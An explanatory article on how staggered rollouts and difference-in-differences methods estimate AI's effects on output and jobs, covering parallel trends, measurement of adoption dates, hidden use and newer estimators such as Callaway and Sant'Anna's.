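# What staggered rollouts can and cannot show about the effects of AI

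## How a rollout study works and what it assumes

In a staggered rollout, a technology reaches different units at different times. The units may be workers, firms, countries or language editions of a website. Artificial intelligence (AI) has spread largely in this way. For example, a company invites its programmers to use a coding assistant a few teams at a time, a hospital gives some doctors note-writing software weeks before others, or a government blocks a chatbot that remains available in a neighboring country. While only some units have the technology, economists can compare them with the rest to estimate AI's effect on output, employment and pay.

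Rollout studies usually use difference-in-differences (DiD), which takes the change in an outcome among adopters and subtracts the change in a comparison group over the same period. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, trace the method to the physician Ignaz Semmelweis in the 1840s and describe it as the most common design for estimating causal effects in the social sciences today.

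### The basic calculation

Take two groups of firms and an index of output per worker. In year 1 nobody has AI and both groups stand at 100. In year 2 the early firms adopt an AI tool and rise to 110, while the late firms, still without it, stay at 100. The estimate is

(110 − 100) − (100 − 100) = 10.

The 110 is the early firms' output with AI, and the 100 next to it is their output before they adopted. The difference includes both the effect of the tool and the effect of anything else that changed for those firms in the meantime, such as an upswing in the economy. The late firms' output is used to measure those other effects, which come to zero here because it was 100 in both years. Subtracting zero from the early firms' gain leaves 10 as the estimated effect in year 2 on the firms that adopted.

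The calculation depends on what the early firms would have produced in year 2 without the tool, which nobody can observe. DiD estimates this output by adding the late firms' change to the early firms' starting point. If the late firms had risen to 104, DiD would put this output at 104 and the estimated effect would shrink to 6.

Economists express this in terms of potential outcomes: the outcomes that one unit would have under each possible adoption date, of which only one ever comes about. Write Yᵢₜ(g) for the outcome of unit i in period t if it adopts in period g, and Yᵢₜ(∞) for its outcome in that same period if it never adopts. All units that adopt at the same date form a cohort. The average effect on one cohort in one period, or cohort-time effect, is then

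ATT(g,t) = E[Yᵢₜ(g) − Yᵢₜ(∞) | Gᵢ = g],

where Gᵢ is the date at which unit i really adopted and E stands for the average over the cohort. ATT abbreviates "average treatment effect on the treated", in a vocabulary that economists share with medicine. It is an effect on adopters only. The late firms might gain more from the same tool, or nothing, and the 10 is no estimate of that.

Averages also depend on weights. The guide by Baker and colleagues uses the example of Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, which some states expanded in 2014 and others later or not at all. If every county counts equally, deaths per 100,000 adults rose by 9.3 in the expanding states and by 9.1 in the others, so the estimated effect is close to zero. If counties are weighted by population, the increases are 3.7 and 6.3, so the estimated effect is 2.6 fewer deaths per 100,000.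 Researchers studying AI must likewise choose whether to estimate the effect for the average firm or the average worker, and a few very large employers can make those estimates differ.

Comparison units are either never-adopters, which do not adopt during the study, or not-yet-adopters, which adopt later in it, as the late firms would if they bought the tool in year 3. Never-adopters may be too unlike the adopters to stand in for them, and not-yet-adopters may have chosen when to adopt based on how business was going.

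With data for many periods, researchers repeat the calculation for each one and plot the results in an event-study graph. The horizontal axis counts periods before and after adoption. The vertical axis gives the DiD estimate relative to the last period before adoption, where the estimate is set to zero. Points to the right show whether the effect grows or fades after adoption, which matters for a technology that people need time to learn. Points to the left should lie near zero because nobody has adopted yet, and a slope there suggests that the two groups were already drifting apart. A flat left side is reassuring but proves little, because the comparison also has to hold after adoption, when no one can observe how the adopters would have done without AI.

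### Why researchers of AI rely on timing

A randomized trial would give cleaner evidence than a staggered rollout, but trials of AI in real workplaces are scarce. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) pooled three of them, covering 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company, and noted that few others existed. Even an employer that wants a trial can struggle to keep a control group. Microsoft ended its experiment with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, earlier than planned because developers in the control group had heard about such tools and were asking for access. Randomizing whole firms is harder still, and access to chatbots is not randomized across countries.

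Comparing users with non-users at a single date is misleading, because adopters were different to begin with. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) finds that among public companies in the United States, firms in the top quarter by revenue are 6.9 percentage points more likely than the rest to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version of OpenAI's chatbot. The gap is 7.2 points within the same industry. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) reports that companies using AI more deeply also have higher stock market valuations relative to their assets, but that this association is much weaker after adjusting for fixed differences between firms. The paper suggests that the causation may run the other way, with highly valued firms more likely to adopt AI.

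DiD removes the fixed part of such differences. If the early firms had started at 150 and risen to 160, the estimate would still be 10, because a constant gap cancels in the subtraction. This is a large part of the method's appeal, and realism is another. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the evidence, describes natural experiments as more realistic than trials but less controlled. In these experiments, events outside the researcher's control determine who has access to AI. One of the review's examples is Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in April 2023.

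### Four assumptions

Parallel trends is the assumption that without AI the outcomes of adopters and comparison units would have changed by the same amount. *Complex Diff-in-Diff Designs*, a textbook chapter by the economist Scott Cunningham, shows that when this assumption fails, the estimate equals the true effect plus the difference between the two underlying trends. If the early firms were going to gain 4 points anyway and the late firms none, only 6 of the 10 points in the example come from AI. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) compares firms by how much of their payroll went to occupations that generative AI can perform, and lists two ways the assumption could fail. Productivity may already have been growing faster at the exposed firms, or the shift in demand for digital services after the pandemic may have reached them at about the same time as AI.

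Whether parallel trends holds depends a lot on why firms adopt AI. It can hold if they adopt because they are permanently large or well run, since permanent differences cancel. It is more doubtful if they adopt after an unusually bad year, because they might have recovered anyway. The assumption also depends on the unit of measurement. If one group grows from 100 to 110 and the other from 200 to 210, both gain 10 points, but the first grows 10% and the second 5%. A researcher who switches from levels to logarithms is therefore making a different assumption.

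The method also assumes that units do not change their behavior in anticipation of adopting. This is doubtful for employment. Davenport and Srinivasan (2026), in *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential*, draw on a survey of executives which suggests that companies are cutting staff because of what AI might soon be able to do. Ma (2026), in *90% of executives say AI hasn’t boosted productivity*, describes companies that cut jobs although most executives see no productivity gain so far. A firm with 100 employees might let 5 go in the year before it adopts AI and 5 more in the year after, while the comparison firms stay at 100. A study that takes its baseline just before adoption would start from 95 and find 5 lost jobs instead of 10. If the comparison firms have also stopped hiring because they expect to adopt soon, the estimate shrinks further.

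A researcher can sometimes fix this by moving the baseline. Baker and colleagues advise dating a policy from its announcement if people react to the announcement. *Identification and Estimation of Staggered Difference-in-Differences with Network Spillovers* (2026) rules out anticipation only at the baseline date, so firms may react at other times before they adopt. But a general expectation that AI will take over certain work has no announcement date, and it is hard to name a recent year that is safely before it.

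No interference means that one unit's adoption does not affect another unit's outcome. Econometricians treat it as part of the "stable unit treatment value assumption", or SUTVA, and many papers build it into their notation without stating it. Competition can violate this assumption. Suppose the early firms rise to 110 as before, but half of that gain comes from clients they took from the late firms, which fall to 95. The calculation now gives 10 − (−5) = 15, although the early firms gained only 10 points.

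Finally, there has to be one well-defined treatment, so that "adopted AI" means the same thing for every adopter in the study. This is hard to ensure because AI products change quickly. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows the developers of one software company over two years. In that time they used two different assistants, Cursor and Claude Code, the company retired Cursor in February 2026, and three new models came out, two of which observers regarded on release as large advances. A developer who began in early 2025 and one who began a year later would both count as adopters of AI coding tools, even though the tools they adopted were quite different. Cui and colleagues therefore limit their result to the Copilot of 2022 and 2023, which mainly completed code as people typed. Estimating the effect for each cohort separately avoids averaging the versions together, but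 it doesn't show whether a later cohort gained more because the tool was better or because the people were different.

### Random and chosen timing

How believable the parallel trends assumption is depends mostly on who or what set the adoption dates. UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's hospital system, could not give an AI note-taking tool to every clinician at once, so Afshar, Resnik and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations*, randomly assigned 66 clinicians to three successive waves. The unnamed company in the study by Cui and colleagues similarly invited 3,054 developers to use Copilot in the autumn of 2023, in a random order, with some teams invited six weeks before others.

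Stanford Health Care also introduced an AI scribe in stages, but *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* describes adoption there as voluntary, with physicians deciding for each patient whether to use it. A physician might well use it only for the visits that produce the longest notes. The difference between notes written with and without the scribe would then reflect differences between the visits as well as the effect of the scribe.

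Many rollouts fall somewhere between a lottery and free choice, with dates that depend on contract renewals or training slots. Roth and Sant'Anna (2021), in *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs*, point to research on closures of American Social Security offices, where local characteristics predicted which offices would close but not when. Among the offices that closed, the timing could be as good as random, even though closure itself was not. Similarly, firms that buy AI differ from firms that never do, but the exact month of purchase may be random. If so, comparing early adopters with later ones is safer than comparing adopters with firms that never adopt. But a rollout schedule isn't necessarily random, since a manager may choose to start with the keenest team.

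If adoption dates are truly random, the researcher doesn't have to argue for parallel trends, because the cohorts differ only by chance. Athey and Imbens (2018), in *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption*, prove that the standard DiD estimator is then unbiased for a weighted average of the effects of adopting at one date rather than another. That average may still be hard to interpret, because the traditional regression can give some effects negative weight.

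The other benefit is precision. With two periods, Roth and Sant'Anna write a whole family of estimators as

(gap between the groups after adoption) − β × (gap before adoption).

DiD sets β at 1. If the dates are random, the gap before adoption is zero on average, so every value of β gives an unbiased estimate and the researcher can choose the most precise one. In a reanalysis of a training program for Chicago police officers, a version of this method for many periods produced standard errors between 1.4 and 8.4 times smaller than those of a modern DiD estimator. Studies of AI would benefit from similar gains in precision. In Cui and colleagues' study of thousands of developers, the headline result, a 26 percent increase in completed tasks, has a standard error of 10 percentage points.

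Randomizing the start dates does not guarantee the other assumptions. Athey and Imbens stress that a researcher can guarantee random dates by design, but not the absence of anticipation. Clinicians who know their wave starts next month can put off paperwork until then, and developers with Copilot can help teammates who are still waiting for it.

### Three faults called contamination

Researchers use "contamination" to describe three problems. The first comes from the analyst's choice of comparison group, the second from people and firms affecting each other, and the third from poor records of who uses AI. A study that avoids one of these problems can still have the others.

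An already-treated comparison compares later adopters with units that have already adopted. If the late firms adopt in year 3 while the early firms are still improving with their tool, the calculation subtracts the early firms' continuing gains from the late firms' effect, so the estimate is too small.

A spillover occurs when adoption by some units changes the outcomes of others, as when the late firms lost clients and fell to 95. Those firms have no AI, but their results differ from what they would have been if no firm had adopted it.

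Hidden use is AI use by units that the study counts as non-adopters, for instance when employees of a late-adopting firm use a chatbot on their own phones. *Misclassification in Difference-in-differences Models* (Denteh and Kédagni, 2022) proves that errors of this general kind bias the DiD estimate and can give it the wrong sign.

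## Finding out who used AI, when, and which version

Few firms or workers record the day they started using AI, so researchers have to infer it from evidence such as a job advertisement, a software installation, a card payment, a file in a code repository, a survey answer, or the day a product became officially available. These dates can be months apart for the same firm.

The right record depends on whether researchers are studying access to a tool, its use, or a particular model, such as GPT-3.5, which ran the original ChatGPT. The effect of access is what happens when people are able to use a tool, whether or not they do, while the effect of use is what happens to the people who use it. Babina (2026), in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, reviews the data available on firms and argues that the choice of measure can change a study's conclusions. Datasets differ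 in whether they cover the invention of AI or its use, a firm's own AI capability or what it outsources, and real activity or investors' perceptions. A bank that patents a fraud detector can therefore count as an adopter in one dataset and a non-adopter in another, while a bank that buys chatbot subscriptions is classified the opposite way.

### What each record dates

Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-search site, counts a firm as an adopter in any period in which it posts at least one AI-related job. This measure misses a law firm that gives every lawyer a chatbot but seeks no AI specialists, and it can count a huge employer because of one advertisement in thousands. The firm may also advertise the job long before the new employee has built anything. Résumés are a closer measure of adoption because they show whom the firm hired. *AI, Firms, and Workers* (Fedyk 2024) uses 535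 million online profiles, which also capture AI staff who joined through acquisitions. Job postings and résumés are useful for studying investment in AI staff, but they don't show who has access to a chatbot or uses one.

Installation and license records give exact dates of access, but they do not show whether anyone opened the program or whether an employee had already been using a free version at home. To estimate the effect of use, a researcher needs activity logs, which the vendor or employer may not share.

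Card payments show when a business first bought an AI product. Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards, publishes an index based on its customers' spending. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that the index put adoption at 55.9% of businesses in September 2026, and that any payment for an AI product during the month counts as adoption. One employee's subscription therefore counts as much as a contract for the whole company. The index leaves out free tools, AI features inside other software, and how heavily people use what they have bought (St. Louis Fed, *Which businesses are using AI technology?*, 2026). This makes a payment stronger evidence that someone has access to AI than that they use it.

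In public software projects, a configuration file with instructions for an AI editor is good evidence of use from the day someone added it. But developers can use the editor without such a file, so a comparison group may include projects that already used it. Researchers can ask about use directly in surveys, but if they survey each firm every 12 weeks, as the US Census Bureau does, they can only tell that a firm started sometime between two surveys. The date of official availability is exact, and individual users do not choose it. Researchers can use it to estimate the effect of legal access, which may be very different from the effect of use.

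Wrong adoption dates distort the estimate even when the list of adopters is right. Suppose a firm starts using a free chatbot in January and first pays for AI in July. Its output index rises from 100 to 106 by June and to 110 by December, while output at comparison firms stays flat. A study that dates adoption by the first payment uses June as its baseline and finds a gain of 4 points instead of 10. If the recorded date is too early, the study counts months without AI as treated, so the effect seems to start near zero and grow, which a researcher could mistake for firms learning to use AI.

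### How far the measures differ

The Census Bureau runs the largest regular survey of AI use by American firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a supplement to that survey from late 2025 and early 2026. In that period, 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, and workers used it for their tasks in 23% of firms. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of firms used AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia at about the same time.

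*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) compares the Census series with the American executive survey and a survey of individuals. The table combines its figures with those from the Census supplement. Weighting by employment gives the share of workers at firms that use AI.

| US survey, around the end of 2025 | What counts as use | Share of firms | Weighted by employment |
|---|---|---|---|
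| Census, firm use | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | 18% | 32% |
| Census, worker use | Workers use AI in their tasks | 23% | 41% |
| Executives, any AI | Any of seven kinds of technology | 69% | 78% |
| Executives, language models only | Text generation with large language models | 46% | 54% |
| Individuals | "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" | n/a | 41% of workers |

Allen thinks the biggest reason for the differences is the mix of firms and the unit of analysis. Large firms use AI more, and about 90% of the firms in the Census sample have fewer than 50 employees, against 38% in the executive survey. But firm size explains only part of the gap between the two firm surveys. Weighting the Census figure by employment raises it from 18% to 32%, still far below the executive survey's 78%. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) reports that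 even among firms with at least 250 employees, only about 30% told the Census Bureau in early 2026 that they used AI, so reweighting the Census answers by firm size could not raise the figure to 78%.

The rest of the gap probably comes from the questions and from who answers them. The executives choose from a list that includes robotics and machine learning for data processing, which may remind them of systems they would otherwise forget. Allen suggests that firms answering the Census may think only of substantial use, and that executives may feel pressure to report AI. People who fill in the Census form do not always know what their colleagues do, and 10–11% answered "do not know" in late 2025. Bonney and colleagues report that only about a tenth of the firms responded during the supplement, so those that did may be unusual.

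For a rollout study, this disagreement is about which firms belong in the comparison group. The Census figures alone imply that at least 5% of all firms report no AI use in any function but have workers who use it. Those firms are about 6% of the apparent non-adopters. If the executives' 69% were right for the same firms, that share would be 62%.

Changes in survey wording can also make firms look like new adopters. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that the Census rate rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, then jumped to about 18%. The jump came when the Census Bureau stopped asking about AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking about "any of its business functions". Allen puts the increase at 7.5 percentage points in manufacturing and 10.6 in professional services. A study that dated adoption by a firm's first "yes" would falsely show a large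 cohort of adopters in November 2025. Subtracting the same change from every firm would not remove the error, because the jump differs by industry.

On October 19, 2026, following an executive order, the Census Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" in the question with "Super Intelligence". "Do not know" answers have since reached 13.9%, but nobody has shown that the new name caused the rise, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026). In the latest Census figures, reported by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 25.0% of businesses use AI and 28.2% expect to use it within six months.

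### ChatGPT in countries where it was prohibited

Official availability would be a good substitute for data on use if people without legal access did not use the product. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) checked whether this held for scientists and ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not offer in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. *Quantitative Science Studies* published the paper the following year (Price, 2025, *Journal Article*).

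Early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, such as "delve" and "intricate". The researchers took abstracts from before ChatGPT's release, had ChatGPT polish them, and trained a classifier to tell the originals from the polished versions. The classifier averages the probabilities from four standard text classifiers and labels an abstract as ChatGPT-assisted if the average exceeds one half. On abstracts it had not seen, including 70 from papers whose authors had declared AI help, it was more accurate than the commercial detectors GPTZero and ZeroGPT. The researchers applied it to 233,997 preprints from bioRxiv and medRxiv, which cover biology and medicine, and 106,357 from arXiv, which covers mainly physics, mathematics and computing. The preprints dated from spring 2019 to March 2024, and the researchers used authors' affiliations to identify which countries the preprints came from.

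By August 2023, about 12.6% of preprints showed signs of ChatGPT. The share was 22.29% for China and 11.07% for countries with legal access. Ernie Bot, the first major Chinese chatbot, opened to the general public only at the end of that month, so Chinese scientists had not simply switched to a legal alternative.

The difference took time to appear. Bao and colleagues look separately at the ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, when no other major chatbot was available to the public. In those weeks, after adjustment for field and month, use in countries with and without access differed by 0.0 percentage points on bioRxiv and medRxiv (standard error 0.9), and use on arXiv was 2.1 points lower in countries without access (standard error 1.3). Over the whole period to March 2024, use in countries without access was 7.9 points higher on bioRxiv and medRxiv and 2.2 points higher on arXiv. Most of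 the evidence of greater use in those countries therefore comes from months when some authors may have used other models.

Greater use in countries without access does not prove that the restrictions had no effect, because scientists who write in a foreign language have more reason to want help. Bao and colleagues therefore compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language. They again found no significant difference in the first ten weeks and higher use in the countries without access, by 2.2 points, over the whole period. This comparison is fairer, but demand may still have been higher in China than in South Korea, for example, and Chinese scientists might have used ChatGPT even more if it had been legal.

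The classifier also detects AI use only in abstracts, so a physicist in Chicago who has ChatGPT write code but not abstracts counts as a non-user. More than 80% of the preprints from countries without access came from China, so the result is weak evidence about Russia or Iran. And scientists may be more eager than other workers to get around a block by buying accounts, foreign phone numbers or access through intermediary servers. Even so, the study shows that legal access is a poor measure of actual use, which is a serious problem for country comparisons that rely on blocked access.

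False positives are a bigger problem for dating when individual scientists adopted AI than for comparing countries. The classifier flagged between 2% and 4.5% of preprints from before ChatGPT's release, mostly by mistake. If the error rate is 3% and errors are independent, a scientist who has written ten abstracts without AI has a 26% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.97¹⁰). Dating adoption by the first flagged abstract would misclassify many productive non-users as adopters.

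### The arithmetic of hidden use

Suppose that everyone's output is 100 before a rollout, that nobody uses AI yet, and that using it raises a person's output by 10%. Afterwards 80% of the treated group and 40% of the comparison group use it. Average output is then 100 + 0.8 × 10 = 108 in the treated group and 104 in the comparison group, so the DiD estimate is 4%. In general,

DiD estimate = (share of treated group using AI − share of comparison group using AI) × effect of use.

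The 4% correctly measures the effect of the rollout on people who could often get AI elsewhere, but it understates the effect of using AI. The formula can also give the wrong sign. Bao and colleagues' shares for August 2023 are 0.1107 for the countries with legal access and 0.2229 for China, so the formula gives (0.1107 − 0.2229) × 10% = −1.1%. A researcher who assumed that nobody in China used ChatGPT would conclude that a useful tool had reduced output.

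Dividing the 4% by the 40-point gap in use recovers the 10% effect only under several conditions. Parallel trends and no interference still have to hold. The rollout must affect output only by getting more people to use AI. If the employer also trained the treated group, the estimated effect of AI will include the gains from training. The measured shares of people using AI must also be accurate. If a survey finds 20% of the comparison group using AI when the truth is 40%, the researcher divides by 60 points and gets 6.7%. If some people already used AI before the rollout, the divisor must be the difference between the two groups' *changes* in use.

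The simple formula also assumes that users in both groups gain equally on average. People who find a tool on their own may well gain more. Suppose that 40% of each group would use AI anyway and gain 15%, while another 40% use it only if the employer provides it and gain 5%. Output rises by 8 points in the treated group and 6 in the comparison group, and dividing the 2-point difference by 0.4 gives 5%. This is the correct gain for people who used AI because of the rollout, but the average gain among all users in the treated group is 10%. If the rollout was not random, the people who would use AI anyway may differ between the two groups, and the result may match neither figure.

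The correction requires only the share of users in each group, not their names. Word-frequency methods can provide these shares for scientific writing. Liang (2025) estimated AI-modified content for whole groups of papers and found up to 22% in computer science. The correction makes the estimate less precise, since dividing by 0.4 multiplies the standard error by at least 2.5.

### Changing versions

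Even a perfect record of use does not show which model people were using. In the spending series that the St. Louis Fed describes, OpenAI's share of paying businesses leveled off after most of 2025, and Anthropic became the provider with the most paying businesses in 2026. Vendors also replace the model behind a subscription while the customer's payments stay the same. Bao and colleagues detect AI use with a classifier trained on the wording of GPT-3.5, which may miss people who switch to a model with a different vocabulary. A fall in detected use might therefore only mean that people had changed models.

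Better models are hard to separate from experience and from differences between cohorts. Suppose that an early cohort adopts in 2024 and gains 4% that year and 8% in 2025, while a late cohort adopts in 2025 and gains 6%. Perhaps each year of experience adds 2 points and better models add another 2. Or perhaps the models did not improve at all, each year of experience adds 4 points, and the late cohort consists of people who gain 2 points more from AI. Both explanations fit all three numbers exactly. Another year of data would not help, because both predict 12% for the early cohort and 10% for the late one in 2026. The difficulty comes from an identity:

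calendar year = year of adoption + years of experience.

A steady improvement over calendar time therefore looks the same as a combination of steady trends across cohorts and with experience.

Random start dates can solve this problem, because the cohorts then differ only by chance. In the example, the 2-point gap between the cohorts in 2025 would measure the effect of a year of experience, and the remaining 2 points of the early cohort's improvement would come from better models. To measure these gains, the researcher needs a group that still has no AI in 2025.

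To estimate the effect of a given model without random dates, a researcher needs to know which model each person used and to find comparable people who used different ones at the same time. Activity logs can provide this if they record the model's name, but job advertisements, card payments and the Census answers cannot. The date a model became available can show which model people used only while there is little else to use, as in ChatGPT's first ten weeks. Most other studies estimate an average effect over whatever models people used during the period.

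## Choosing comparison units when adoption dates differ

Once researchers know who adopted AI and when, they have to decide whose outcomes to compare. With a single adoption date, they compare adopters with everyone else. With several dates, they can use a firm that adopts in 2024 as a comparison unit for one that adopted in 2023, and in a careless analysis they will also use the 2023 adopter as a comparison unit for the 2024 adopter. Researchers face this choice often. Baker, Larcker and Wang (2022), in *How much should we trust staggered difference-in-differences estimates?*, counted 407 papers with staggered designs in ten leading finance and accounting journals between 2000 and 2019.

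### How the traditional regression fails

The traditional tool is the two-way fixed effects regression,

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + βDᵢₜ + εᵢₜ.

Here αᵢ is a constant for each unit, λₜ is a constant for each period, and εᵢₜ is the error. Dᵢₜ is 0 before unit i adopts and 1 afterwards. Researchers read the single number β as the effect of adoption. With two groups and two periods, β equals the simple DiD estimate, so the regression seemed safe to extend to more complicated rollouts.

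Suppose there are equal numbers of early and late firms. The early firms adopt AI in period 2 and the late firms in period 3. Without AI, every firm would have stayed at 100.

| Output per worker | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early firms | 100 | 110 | 130 |
| Late firms | 100 | 100 | 110 |

For the early firms, the true effect is 10 in period 2 and 30 in period 3. For the late firms, it is 10 in period 3. The average of these three effects is 16.7, but the regression gives β = 0.

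Parallel trends holds exactly in this example, nobody anticipates adoption, and there is no random noise. The error comes from the choice of comparisons. The economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon proved that β is a weighted average of all the two-group, two-period DiD calculations in the data. Here there are two:

- early firms compared with late firms, periods 1 to 2: (110 − 100) − (100 − 100) = 10
- late firms compared with early firms, periods 2 to 3: (110 − 100) − (130 − 110) = −10

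The calculation for periods 1 to 2 is valid because the late firms do not have AI yet. The calculation for periods 2 to 3 is an already-treated comparison. It uses the early firms' gain of 20 to estimate how the late firms' output would have changed without AI. But AI caused that gain, because its effect on the early firms grew from 10 to 30. Subtracting the gain makes a tool that raised the late firms' output by 10 appear to have lowered it by 10.

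The weight on each calculation is proportional to

(share of all observations used)² × n(1 − n) × d(1 − d),

where n is the newly adopting cohort's share of the units in the calculation, and d is the share of the periods in which that cohort has AI. Each calculation uses four of the six numbers in the table, with n = ½ and d = ½, so each gets (2/3)² × ¼ × ¼ = 1/36. The weights are equal, and

β = ½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0.

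The problem can also be seen in the weights on the true effects. In the regression, each observation counts according to an adjusted version of adoption, which Athey and Imbens write as adoption minus its average for the unit, minus its average for the period, plus its overall average. For the early firms in period 3 this is 1 − 2/3 − 1 + 1/2 = −1/6. The negative sign means that these firms count as part of the comparison group although they have AI. After rescaling, the three true effects have weights of 1, −½ and ½:

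1 × 10 − ½ × 30 + ½ × 10 = 0.

The more the early firms gain in period 3, the lower the estimate. If their output had reached 140, β would have been −5, even though AI raised output at every firm that adopted it.

Including firms that never adopt reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If a third group of the same size never adopts and stays at 100, β rises to 10, still well below 16.7, because the early firms' effect of 30 now has a weight of zero. The regression is reliable if the effect is the same for every adopter and never changes. That is unlikely for AI, because people take time to learn the tools and the models keep improving.

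Many researchers replace β with a separate coefficient for each period before and after adoption, as in an event-study graph. The economists Liyang Sun and Sarah Abraham proved that these coefficients can still mix effects from different periods. In the example, this regression correctly returns 10 for the first period of use and 30 for the second, but only because both cohorts gain 10 in their first period. If the late firms adopted a better model and reached 115 instead of 110, the coefficient for the first period of use would stay at 10. The regression would add the extra 5 points to the constant for period 3, and its estimate for the early firms' second period would fall from 30 to 25.

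### Estimators without already-treated comparisons

Several newer estimators never use adopters as comparison units. The most direct approach comes from Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, who estimate each cohort-time effect separately and average afterwards. Write ΔYᵢ(g,t) for the change in unit i's outcome between period g − 1, the last one before cohort g adopts, and period t. Then

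ATT(g,t) = E[ΔYᵢ(g,t) | Gᵢ = g] − E[ΔYᵢ(g,t) | Gᵢ > t].

The condition Gᵢ > t selects units that still have no AI in period t, including never-adopters. To compare with never-adopters only, a researcher replaces it with Gᵢ = ∞. The method requires parallel trends between each cohort and its comparison units from adoption onwards, and units must not react before they adopt. With Callaway and Sant'Anna's method, researchers can also give more weight to comparison units that resemble the adopters, for instance in industry or size, so that parallel trends has to hold only among similar units.

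In the example, ATT(2,2) = (110 − 100) − (100 − 100) = 10, which is correct. Estimating ATT(2,3) and ATT(3,3) requires firms that still have no AI in period 3, and there are none.

If the third group of never-adopters exists, the researcher can estimate all three effects, which are 10, 30 and 10, but must then decide how to average them. Weighting them equally gives 16.7. Averaging within each cohort first gives 20 for the early firms and 10 for the late ones, or 15 overall. Baker, Larcker and Wang report that Callaway and Sant'Anna recommend this average to researchers who want a single number. Averaging by length of use gives 10 for the first period and 30 for the second, but the 30 comes only from the early firms.

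Sun and Abraham's own estimator is a regression with a separate coefficient for every combination of cohort and time since adoption. It compares adopters with never-adopters or, if there are none, with the last cohort to adopt. For each length of time since adoption, it averages the effects across cohorts, weighting each cohort by its size. It gives the same cohort-time effects as Callaway and Sant'Anna's method when both use never-adopters as the comparison group and neither adjusts for other characteristics. In the example, the late firms are the last cohort, so the researcher discards period 3 and again finds 10.

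Clément de Chaisemartin and Xavier D'Haultfœuille compare units that have just changed their status with units that have not. *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021), a survey of these methods, notes that in a staggered rollout their estimator equals Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimate for the first period of use when not-yet-adopters are the comparison group. Their estimator therefore also returns 10, but it averages only these immediate effects and leaves out any later growth.

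Its advantage is that it also covers units that stop using a technology, as when a company retires a coding assistant. But it then assumes that past use has no effect on present outcomes, which is false if programmers keep skills they learned from the assistant. A later version, in *Difference-in-Differences Estimators of Intertemporal Treatment Effects* (2020), allows past use to affect present outcomes and compares units that started from the same level of treatment. For example, it compares a firm that goes from 10 AI licenses to 100 with firms that stay at 10, which is useful when some firms already had AI before the data began.

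The imputation method of Kirill Borusyak, Xavier Jaravel and Jann Spiess first runs a regression on only the observations without AI, which gives one constant for each unit and one for each period. The sum of an adopter's constant and the period's constant predicts what its outcome would have been without AI, and the estimated effect is the actual outcome minus this prediction. Researchers usually average the effects over all adopters and periods, but they can choose other weights. In the example, the three observations without AI are all 100, so the prediction for the early firms in period 2 is 100 and the effect is 10. The regression gives no constant for period 3, because every firm has AI by then.

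Imputation assumes parallel trends among all cohorts in all periods, including those before anyone adopts. It uses every earlier period as the baseline, whereas Callaway and Sant'Anna use only the last one. This often makes imputation more precise. It also reduces the error when firms start cutting jobs just before adoption, but increases the error when adopters were already on a steadily different trend. In the earlier example, firms cut 5 of their 100 employees in the year before adopting AI and 5 more in the year after, and Callaway and Sant'Anna's method would miss the first 5. If the firms had 100 employees in each of the four years before the cuts, imputation measures the fall from a five-year average of 99 and finds 9 of the 10 lost jobs. If instead the adopters were always going to grow by one employee a year more than the never-adopters, Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimate is wrong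 by 1 in the first year of AI use, and the imputation estimate by 3.

The choice of baseline can matter as much in real data. In the Medicaid example in Baker and colleagues' guide, the average effect on states that expanded in 2014 is 0.7 fewer deaths per 100,000 adults when the baseline is 2013 alone, and 2.5 fewer when it is the average of 2009 to 2013.

Stacked designs stay closest to the traditional regression. For each cohort, the researcher builds a separate dataset containing that cohort and units that have no AI during a fixed window around the cohort's adoption date, then stacks the datasets and runs one regression with separate unit and period constants for each dataset. Parallel trends must hold within each dataset. The regression weights the cohorts to make the estimate precise, so the result can differ from the simple average over adopters. In the example, only the early firms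 have a valid dataset, covering periods 1 and 2, and the estimate is 10.

### When nearly everyone adopts

None of these estimators can recover the effects in period 3, and observing more firms would not help. Output in that period is 130 at the early firms and 110 at the late firms, and both numbers include the effect of AI. If output without AI would have stayed at 100, the effects are 30 and 10. If an economic upswing would have lifted every firm to 110, they are 20 and 0. If it would have lifted them to 120, AI helped the early firms by 10 and hurt the late firms by 10. Under parallel trends, we can learn only the difference between the two effects from the data. That difference is 20, the extra output the early firms gained by starting a period sooner.

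When every unit eventually adopts, Baker and colleagues advise dropping all data from the last cohort's adoption date onward. The last cohort then serves as the never-adopting comparison group and has no estimated effect of its own. Units that already had AI in the first period also drop out, because they have no earlier outcomes to use as a baseline.

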